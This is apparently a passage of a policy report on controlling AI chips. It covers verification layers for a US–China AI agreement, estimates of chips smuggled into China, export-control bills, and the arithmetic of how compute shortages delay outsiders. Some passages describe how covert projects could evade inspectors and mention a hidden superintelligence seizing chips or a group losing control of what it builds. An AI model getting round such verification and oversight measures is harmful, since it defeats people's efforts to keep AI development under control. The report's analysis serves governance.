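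Finding the chips may be easier than it sounds. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, report that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that owners could declare. The first verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. All these figures come from the plan's supporters. According to a guide by Timewell, a Japanese company, the supporters were still correcting the scenario and its supplements in late September.

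The designs then diverge, because Plan A lets developers who comply keep growing. Starting in the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models at those sites as the two governments raise the capability ceiling. In the middle of the decade, a long halt begins at the level of the best human experts, during which the companies use their existing systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Other countries that follow the rules get access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. An outside company unwilling to give up its ambitions for the sake of safety might well exchange its independence for a legal supply of chips.

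Both designs can do without the outsider's consent, but they need the consent of the US and Chinese governments, and neither government has given it so far. The MIRI researchers say the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist.

### How inspectors would know

Two governments that distrust each other will not accept a signed agreement as proof of compliance. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews. Inspectors must check that what a developer says about its large-scale computing is true, and that it has no large-scale computing it hasn't disclosed. The researchers use "large-scale" to mean thousands of AI chips running for months.

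They propose six largely independent ways of checking, which they call layers. One uses security features built into the chips, which could keep a protected record of what each chip did. This could be the most precise method, but a government would have to trust chips that its rival may have designed, and owners might have to replace insecure chips.

Two other layers use equipment outside the chips. Network taps would copy the traffic between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the work the owner declared. Sensors would measure a physical quantity, such as power consumption, to estimate how much computing a site had done. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trusted, then check that all the declared work added up to the estimated total. If the estimate from power consumption was 100 units of computing and the owner could account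 for only 70, the owner would have to explain the other 30.

The remaining three layers rely on people. They are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying by national intelligence agencies. Governments could start on these almost at once because none needs new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. A project with a few loyal employees who lie well could defeat the first two together, so a government shouldn't count them as separate chances to catch it.

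Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined attacker. They expect that cheaters could get around the chip-based and external layers until engineers make substantial progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology for Plan A could be ready in one to two years. Parts of it look cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the lines between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01 percent to the cost of the site. Traffic inside the building is much heavier, and taps there would probably have to be phased in.

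A tap or a power meter also works only if it is in the building where the chips are. The MIRI researchers reject the idea that remote checks could replace the search for existing chips, partly because the owner of a hidden chip can decline to update its software. Some AI also runs outside data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to verify several kinds of agreement, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Inspectors might never encounter a developer outside the agreement who is building a narrow military system.

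### When a few chips are enough

Everything above assumes that dangerous AI needs a lot of chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited by better algorithms and hardware, and by narrow models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. They advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, mainly to protect privacy, and to review the controlled technologies periodically. That advice is sensible now, but it gets harder to follow as small-scale computing becomes more capable.

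The MIRI researchers calculate that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch falls at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below one H100 within three years to give the same protection. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which the researchers doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case. They want to restrict research so that such monitoring never becomes necessary.

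Steady progress would give governments some warning, but a sudden jump might not. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about 7.2, or roughly two years' progress at once. Methods would have to improve about 1,800-fold for a 16-chip cluster to do in 100 days what now takes 29,000 chips. That would take nearly four advances as large as the transformer, or nearly seven years of threefold annual gains. On this evidence, one more advance of that size would weaken chip control without ending it.

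Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, wrote in 2025 that how soon the most powerful AI arrives currently depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results. Once they had found and developed the necessary new approach, he thought, tens of thousands of people and groups around the world would probably be able to train superintelligence from scratch. If he is right, controls on large clusters do not restrain the researchers who determine the timing.

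The human brain is the usual evidence that a low-compute method is possible. One common estimate puts its computing power at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a single H100. Over thirty years, that adds up to about 10²⁴ operations, which is about the amount that MIRI's agreement would ban. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore be trained legally with approval, or on 16 unregistered chips in five years. The comparison leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain, and nobody knows how to write the algorithm, but it makes it hard to claim that such a method can't exist.

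Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* argued about how likely a small group is to make such a discovery. One thought that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. If so, a group with few chips would rarely make the discovery or benefit much from other people's. The history of the transformer gives this view only mixed support. The transformer came from Google, a rich company, but Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used amounts of data and compute similar to those already available.

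If the danger is an idea, governments might try to keep it secret. One reader wanted security clearances for researchers and penalties for spreading advanced methods, and pointed out that the United States has restricted information about military radar since the Second World War. Plan A does nearly the opposite. It requires developers to publish their algorithms, in the hope that companies will spend less on finding better ones if they cannot keep them for themselves. Plan A also calls for regulators to restrain this research directly. Another participant in the discussion saw a problem with secrecy. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient algorithm, and they are the two parties best able to run it in secret.

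Publication helps outsiders more than secrecy does, at least once there is a method they have enough compute to run. Plan A accepts that risk because it expects most progress during the agreement to come from additional chips, which outsiders can't get from published research. That is reasonable unless Byrnes is right that the next method will need little compute, in which case Plan A would publish the method outsiders were missing.

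### Time for defence

People who expect chip control to lose its effect over time often value it for the time it gives others to prepare. If an outsider will have a dangerous capability in 2032 instead of 2029, governments and companies have three more years to make that capability less harmful. Much of the work is familiar. Defenders can use the leading models to find and repair security flaws in the computer systems of power grids, hospitals and banks before attackers have models as good. To defend against engineered diseases, governments can require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, watch for unfamiliar pathogens and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. AI laboratories can protect their model weights from theft, the first job Heim and colleagues give to cloud providers.

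Better detection is also a defence, because an outsider who evades the first inspections might still be caught by later ones. The AI Futures Project assumes that reliable lie detectors and privacy-preserving inspection will exist by 2040, and that governments will then be very confident that nobody is hiding a project. The assumption about lie detectors is a strong one, since earlier ones have been less reliable than people hoped.

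Governments could also steer chips towards beneficial and defensive uses, as Sastry and colleagues suggest, so that defenders have more computing power than attackers. A rule that slows everyone equally would not give them this advantage. Defenders need the stronger models first, and enough time to fix the weaknesses they find with them. If the leader is a year ahead but hospitals take two years to replace a vulnerable system, attackers still have a year to exploit it.

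The MIRI researchers think defence is worth having but cannot be the main plan. They argue that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and that attackers may have a temporary advantage even where defenders would eventually win. Superintelligence might also invent new forms of attack, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one such technology would be too hard to defend against.

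Their objection is much stronger for superintelligence than for the systems most outsiders will have in the next few years. A small group using a model the leaders surpassed a year ago can mostly do things defenders have already had a chance to see, and a patched flaw stays patched whichever model the attacker uses. Delay therefore gives some protection against that group, even if it gives none against an outsider who builds something far beyond anybody's experience.

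### Freeze all compute, or let compliant developers grow

People who accept chip control disagree most sharply about everybody else's chips. A reader of *AI 2040* asked why governments willing to adopt Plan A would not also destroy many of the existing chips, factories and lithography machines, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. He thought rebuilding the supply chain and training leading systems again would take 10 to 20 years, so the collapse of the agreement would be much less alarming.

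A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with, say, 100,000 chips might gain a large advantage if everyone else had stopped, whereas it would gain little over rivals whose lawful computing kept growing. He imagined a world in 2040 that had adapted to very little computing while negotiations over restarting AI dragged on. By then the hidden project might have algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient as in 2030 and might be only a few years from automating AI research.

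The size of the effect depends on what happens to the visible stock. The first two rows below use the scenario's figure for the start of 2029 and the approximate present stock, and the third is only an illustration.

| Visible chips (H100-equivalents) | Visible chips for each of the 100,000 hidden ones |
|---|---|
| Growth to 200 million | 2,000 |
| Freeze at 20 million | 200 |
| Destruction of all but 1 million | 10 |

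In a freeze, even the 200 visible chips would not be training anything new, so the hidden project would gain on the leaders every year. If compliant developers could keep adding chips, the hidden project would fall further behind as long as they used the extra chips to advance. Plan A's planned halt in the mid-2030s would let it catch up again, which is one reason Plan A aims to finish with the agreement within a decade or two.

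The reader was not persuaded. He thought most of a covert project's chips would break after about five years, and that the project could not replace them without factories. He also expected governments that had blown up their own lithography machines to watch for cheats and attack any they found. He thought a hidden superintelligence would have less to work with in a world without huge data centres and robots. Under Plan A, he argued, it might seize a few percent of an enormous stock of chips and do far more damage with them than with its own chips.

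He also doubted that regulators could restrain algorithms, as Plan A requires. He described a small agency that receives a vague paper from a foreign company, spends months arguing about it and finds that everyone has already copied the method. He thought governments could not slow algorithmic progress by more than about a factor of two this way, and would do better to regulate physical machines. He is probably right that a factory is easier to inspect than a research programme.

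Another participant supported the claim about rebuilding by citing China, which he said had been trying to build an extreme ultraviolet machine since about 2019. According to press reports he cited, former ASML engineers there completed a prototype in 2025, and the government wanted working chips from it by 2028. If China met that target, a rich state with access to experienced engineers would have taken about nine years to make working chips, and it would still have to make them in quantity. A state rebuilding without a surviving industry to buy parts from might need longer.

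The MIRI researchers take a position between the two. Their agreement stops large-scale training but keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. They admit that this lets a country break out quickly, whereas breaking out might take a decade or more if the chips and factories were gone. They hope inspection and enforcement will compensate for the shorter breakout time.

On hidden chips, though, they disagree with the table's logic, arguing that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips" and not just from their share of the total. Which view is right depends on what the hidden project would do. If a state wants to overpower its rivals, its share matters, and growth in the number of chips elsewhere protects those rivals. If the danger is that a reckless group loses control of what it builds, 100,000 chips are as dangerous in a world with 200 million others as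 in a world with one million, unless the other chips are running defences that can contain what the group built.

How long an agreement lasts matters too. Astral Codex Ten notes that the American-Russian START treaties lasted a few decades before expiring in 2026, while the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. A freeze that ends after two years leaves the world roughly where it was, with outsiders closer to the frontier. If the number of chips grows during those two years instead, compliant developers end up further ahead, but they also have many more chips that governments could turn to dangerous work as soon as the agreement failed. Destroying the factories would protect against that for the longest time, but it would also be the hardest option to get any government to accept.

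Someone who had worked on *AI 2040* for months proposed a compromise that would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve, and expected it to gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A member of the AI Futures Project had said that the choice between growth and dismantling was not obvious, even with the team's own model of hidden projects. The compromise would work well against an outside company, which could not get around a worldwide shortage by spending more. It would be least effective against a hidden project that already had its chips and could use every improvement other people published.

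## How many chips an outsider can get

A hidden project's capabilities would depend first on how many chips it could collect. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The buyers never agreed to the restriction and many have evaded it, so their purchases are the best available evidence of how well a supply restriction keeps chips from people who reject it.

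China is a hard test for the controls because its buyers are numerous and rich and, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes, selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal there. A company in a country that enforced the controls would have no such open market. The United States has also made smuggling easier by spending little on enforcement. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers' profits in just three reported cases were more than double the annual budget for enforcing export controls. A government that tried harder could probably withhold more chips.

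### Two ways to count smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock, roughly what xAI had at the time, and about a third of the AI compute in China. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of the AI compute in China.

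Nobody can directly count the chips smuggled into China, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from chips that went missing outside China and from chips on sale inside it. The two estimates should roughly agree, because almost every smuggled chip is diverted from the lawful supply and then sold in China.

The first method starts with allegations from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up almost 90 percent of that. In the larger one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI converts into 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the other, journalists reported that the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing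 50,000 would equal 111,000 H100-equivalents. No court had confirmed either allegation when Epoch AI published its estimate. Megaspeed says it obeys export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

Epoch AI then lowers the total, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raises it to account for undiscovered smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

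The second method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers. For 2025, when journalists published fewer counts, it assumes between 20 and 200. One dealer might sell 200 chips a year and another 12,000. Epoch AI allows for even larger sales between April and July 2025, when the United States also blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It adds roughly a fifth for buyers who don't use dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

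Epoch AI combined the results by averaging random draws from the two distributions, giving the first more weight. Averaging narrows the interval, but this is fully justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. The errors are not quite independent, because several cases appear in both methods and much of the evidence for both comes from the same news reports. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

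### How much smuggling comes to light

Most of the uncertainty in the first method comes from the detection rate, the share of all diversion that investigators or journalists have found. Epoch AI uses a median estimate of 25 percent. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew partly on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent).

The published medians imply that about 130,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversion really reached China, because 130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000, which is close to Epoch AI's 530,000. With that number fixed, changing only the detection rate gives:

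| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 217,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 |

Epoch AI gives the 90 percent range for the detection rate as 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. The discrepancy has a fairly small effect on the total. Raising the rate from 60 to 80 percent lowers the total by about 54,000 chips, less than half the reduction from raising it from 10 to 11 percent.

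Detection often comes too late to slow the buyers down. Epoch AI expects a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier deals. But by then the buyers may have used the chips for a year or more. Measuring how well the controls work would also require knowing how many chips officials stopped before delivery, and Epoch AI's database leaves out failed attempts.

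### Three estimates that share their evidence

Two earlier estimates are lower, though all the intervals overlap. CNAS put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000, and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* took this as its figure for 2024 and added an estimate of its own for 2025. Epoch AI's comparison, in H100-equivalents, gives these medians:

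| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The totals differ partly because of which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI's total is about 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47 percent higher in computing power, because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A Blackwell B200 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100. Converting to H100-equivalents also reduces CNAS's 140,000 chips to 103,000 in the table, because some of them were older A100s. ChinaTalk treated all of those chips as equal to an H100.

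The similarity of the three estimates is only modest evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's number and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS. One new case can also change an estimate a lot. News of the Supermicro charges raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000. A few undiscovered cases of that size would raise all three estimates.

### Where the rest of China's compute comes from

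Smuggling accounts for only part of what Chinese developers can use. ChinaTalk added up four sources:

| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Compute rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

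The total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14 percent of the world's 20 million. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the compute that China's models would need and also got about 2.8 million. The analysts did not compare their work until both had finished, so this agreement is better evidence than the agreement among the smuggling estimates. Even so, ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

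A Chinese official has claimed that the country's AI compute reached 1.59 million petaFLOP a second by the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations), which is the peak speed of about 1.6 million H100s. If the official measured speed in the same way and counted only machines in China, this is reasonably close to the 1.8 million in the first three rows.

The figure for lawful imports is the most certain of the four, because the sellers publish accounts. But counting these chips in H100-equivalents understates their usefulness. China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they do arithmetic slowly. Because an H20 moves data in and out of memory quickly, ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

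Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the computing power counted as Chinese-made, but the Taiwanese company TSMC may have made much of the silicon in its chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that TSMC produced more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei's chips after the United States had restricted such work. Huawei's 910B chip uses one die and its 910C uses two, so two million would be about enough for all the Huawei chips that ChinaTalk counts. TSMC says it complied with the controls, and it has stopped supplying the customer that ordered the dies.

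Without TSMC, Huawei depends on SMIC. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with about 90 percent at TSMC using a comparable process. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million for the United States. Epoch AI's figure is similarly low, at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's compute. A B300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so Huawei would produce roughly 160,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI is right about smuggling, China got more computing power from smuggled chips in 2025 than Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

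The largest source, rented compute, has mostly been legal. American export law controls the movement of a chip, and a developer who rents a chip abroad never moves it. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these machines for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between China and the data centre. A reader objected that this delay hardly affects training. That seems right, since the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the building, and the developer can wait an extra fraction of a second for a progress report. The reader thought China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

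These sources show what Chinese developers obtained, but not how much the restriction withheld, because nobody knows what they would have bought without it. Epoch AI says smuggled chips could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which suggests scarcity, but CNAS cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. CNAS also found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were made with Chinese chips. Developers there were still getting the foreign hardware they preferred, though perhaps not as much as they wanted.

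### Enforcement by December 2026

American policy kept changing while smugglers were evading it. The United States blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, after which China restricted its import. In December 2025, President Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025). By November 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it could get a licence to sell. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. An outsider's lawful supply can therefore grow or shrink because of trade policy unrelated to AI safety.

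Officials uncovered large cases, but slowly. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list a month later. The Justice Department has since taken charge of a criminal investigation, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals in another case in November 2025 and three people in the Supermicro case in March 2026. Epoch AI thinks breaking up several large operations may have reduced smuggling, but it has no figures for 2026.

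By Epoch AI's count, the publicly alleged cases of chip diversion alone come to about a quarter of the compute that China had made or lawfully imported by the end of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's claim, reported by Infobae, that the known diversion is "insignificant" compared with what China already has. Even if only half of the chips in those cases arrived, they would be several times as many as a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires.

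The main proposal against smuggling is the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make chipmakers track the location of their advanced chips. According to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026), they would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Companies could check locations by inspecting sites, collecting sworn statements or having each chip report its position when it connects. An industry association to which Nvidia belongs called such requirements untested and potentially unworkable, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

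The act would reveal where a diverted chip was but wouldn't let anybody switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. That would let officials stop an outsider from using chips it already had, whereas the act would mainly help to identify the seller and refuse the next order.

Two related bills address other sources of chips. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the White House added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres. The Match Act would press allied countries to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Early in December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach both bills and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill.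 All three were likely to become law, because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, but they had not yet done so. A separate bill to pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines passed the Senate in May, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, and then went to the House.

The main proposal for controlling rented compute is the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled chips and punish violations. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval.

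On 16 November, before the Senate acted, the Commerce Department ordered overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify the end users. It also added licence requirements for chip sales to five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion. The rule took effect immediately, but too late to have changed any of the estimates above. Identifying a customer doesn't cut off its access, so the effect will depend on whether officials follow up.

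### What Plan A expects a covert project to hide

The Chinese figures come from a period of weak enforcement. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* assumes much stronger enforcement. Its supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader in the discussion of the plan, estimates that China could still get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both countries act competently.

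In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The supplement's median was 1.5 million (0.75 percent) at the time of the discussion, but the covert project in the scenario has about 500,000 (0.25 percent), a third as many. The AI Futures Project says the median doesn't yet allow for the chance that inspectors find the chips. That may explain some of the difference. The team also says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

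Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips amount to about 3.3 percent of the world's current stock. Plan A's median is less than a quarter of that share, and its lower limit is about a thirtieth of it. A reduction this large is plausible if two governments inspect data centres and audit every factory, but no existing programme has achieved one.

Diverting chips a government already owns is easier than smuggling in one way, because nothing has to cross a border. It is harder in another, because the government has to keep the chips secret while using them, whereas Chinese companies with smuggled Nvidia chips had little need to hide them from their own authorities. Exposure is also a greater threat to a covert project, which a single discovery could end, than to a smuggling market, which can survive if investigators find a quarter of its deals. If a project made ten separate acquisitions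 and each had an independent 25 percent chance of coming to light, the chance that all ten stayed secret would be less than 6 percent. Real acquisitions wouldn't be independent, but a detection rate too low to stop a market may still be high enough to make a secret project very risky.

### What these quantities buy

The same leak matters much more to some outsiders than to others. The table uses the earlier assumptions of 100 days of training at 40 percent of peak speed. It also assumes that all the chips work on one model and that the state-backed laboratory has half of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million.

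| Outsider | H100-equivalents | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Small group | 100 | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Outside company | 29,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| State-backed laboratory | 1.4 million | 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Covert project in Plan A's scenario | 500,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

These are upper limits. Smuggled chips arrive in batches of different types, and ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them. A MIRI paper of May 2026 considers training spread over many sites, which matters to inspectors who look mainly for large data centres.

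The export controls on China are nearly irrelevant to the small group. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers delivered about 6,600 times the 100 chips the group needs, so even a hundredth of that supply would be far more than enough. In most countries the group could also buy or rent that many chips lawfully. At the 2025 price, 100 H100s cost about $3 million, and money would limit the group long before export law did.

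An outside company needs about 4 percent as many chips as are thought to have been smuggled into China to do a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each of the two largest alleged diversions was several times that size, so the quantity isn't out of reach. At one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, the chips would cost $1.35 billion to $1.8 billion instead of $900 million, and the company would have broken the law in any country that enforced the controls. Keeping up with the leaders would be much harder. OpenAI's 10 to 15 percent of world supply comes to 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents, at least three times the smuggled total.

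A state-backed laboratory in China can already get enough chips for a frontier training run. Half of the country's supply would be 48 times what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. But the laboratory lacks the chips to run as many experiments and serve as many customers as the American companies combined, and China's supply is spread among many firms. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced compute at barely 1 percent, though that figure is now old. A government could change this by concentrating chips in one laboratory, which would leave fewer for every other firm that wanted them.

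Better enforcement would hurt this laboratory more than any other outsider. Smuggled and rented compute together make up about 52 percent of ChinaTalk's total. A cloud provider can close an account in a day, so a strict rule on remote access could quickly remove up to a third of the supply. Smuggled chips would keep working until they broke or became obsolete, so stopping smuggling would only prevent the stock from growing.

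A quarter of one percent of the world's chips would be enough for the covert project to do 17 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time, because the scenario assumes ten times as many chips as exist today. If an agreement began with the present 20 million chips and the same percentages escaped, the covert project would have between 20,000 and 280,000. With 20,000, it would need almost five months for one such run. An early agreement would therefore leave the covert project with fewer chips, provided that inspectors are as effective at the start as they would be in 2029.

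### Data that would narrow the estimates

Rented compute and smuggling account for most of the uncertainty about China's supply. ChinaTalk's interval is more than a million H100-equivalents wide for each of them, compared with 175,000 for lawful imports and 540,000 for Chinese-made chips.

Companies already hold much of the missing information. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would answer. Requiring cloud providers to verify and report their customers would supply much of this information, especially if the rule also covered the smaller providers in Southeast Asia, about which ChinaTalk knows least. The November rule may produce some of these data, but outsiders can use them only if the Commerce Department publishes totals. Several manufacturers of Chinese-made chips plan to sell shares and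 will have to disclose their sales in a prospectus.

Trials in the Supermicro and Megaspeed smuggling cases could establish how many of the chips reached China. If no one is charged in the Megaspeed case, Nvidia could still account for the 50,000 processors it didn't find. New counts of dealers would improve the second method, since the 2025 figures are based on limited reporting.

Location checks would do more, because they could replace the guess about detection with a measurement. Infobae reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool can show customers which country their chips are in, though Nvidia hasn't said whether it would work against smuggling. Suppose officials chose 1,000 exported chips at random, asked the owners to prove where the chips were, and got no satisfactory answer for 50. About 5 percent of exported chips would then be unaccounted for, with a margin of error of less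 than 1.5 percentage points. Some of those chips would be broken or badly documented rather than smuggled, and inspectors would have to visit a few sites to find out how many.

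## How long a shortage of compute delays an outsider

An outsider who has too few chips to reach some capability today may reach it later with the same chips, because better methods reduce the compute that training requires. Newer chips also provide more compute for the same money. A shortage therefore usually delays an outsider, and the delay is shorter when methods and chips improve faster.

### A formula for the wait

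Suppose that a capability requires *N* FLOP of training compute today and an outsider can afford only *B*. Better methods divide the requirement by *a* each year, while the compute the outsider can afford grows by a factor *g*. After *T* years the requirement is *N* ÷ *a*ᵀ and the outsider can afford *B* × *g*ᵀ. These are equal when (*a* × *g*)ᵀ = *N* ÷ *B*, so the wait in years is

*T* = ln(*N* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln(*a* × *g*),

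where ln is the natural logarithm. A rule that cuts the outsider's compute by a factor *k* adds ln *k* ÷ ln(*a* × *g*) years. This is the report's own arithmetic, not a published forecast.

For example, a capability might need 10²⁶ FLOP when an outsider has 10²⁴, a hundredth as much. On the earlier assumptions, about 290 H100s perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and those chips cost roughly $9 million. This example also assumes that the outsider's spending stays constant and that a dollar buys 37 percent more computing each year (*g* = 1.37), which is slightly slower than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years.

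| Yearly gain from better methods (*a*) | Wait | Extra wait if the outsider has a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 6-fold | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 16-fold | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |

The rates of 16 and 60 are assumptions, chosen to show what happens if an outsider who copies others improves much faster than the field as a whole. Even at the slowest rate in the table, taking away nine-tenths of the outsider's chips delays it by less than two years.

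A second tenfold cut would add as much delay as the first. But a cut causes no delay if the outsider still has enough chips afterwards. A state-backed laboratory with half of China's chips could lose nine-tenths of them and still do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on schedule.

Slowing the improvement of methods also lengthens the wait, and it makes a shortage of chips more effective:

| | All of the outsider's chips | A tenth of them |
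|---|---|---|
| Methods improve 3-fold a year | 3.3 years | 4.9 years |
| Methods improve 2-fold a year | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |

Separately, the two measures add 1.6 and 1.3 years, or 2.9 in total. Together they add 3.6 years, because the cut in chips leaves the outsider with a larger gap and slower progress in methods means any gap takes longer to close. Slowing that progress from threefold to twofold reduces its pace by 37 percent in logarithmic terms, which is less than the halving that even a sceptical reader of *AI 2040* thought regulators might achieve.

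### How fast methods have improved

The best-known estimate of about threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 measurements from 2012 to 2023 of how well language models predict text in standard collections. They fitted an equation in which a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow, and the same model size and amount of data give a lower error each year. If a newer model did as well as an older one that had used more compute, they attributed the difference in compute to better methods.

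They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7-fold a year. The 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to gains of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. That range just includes the sixfold rate at the top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten equations that fitted best, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or 1.6-fold to 256-fold a year. The top of that range is hard to believe, but it shows how weakly the data constrain fast rates. One reason is that developers tended to introduce new methods and larger budgets at the same time, so it is hard to tell which improved the models. Extending the trend gives a 22,000-fold total gain between 2014 and 2023, yet no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

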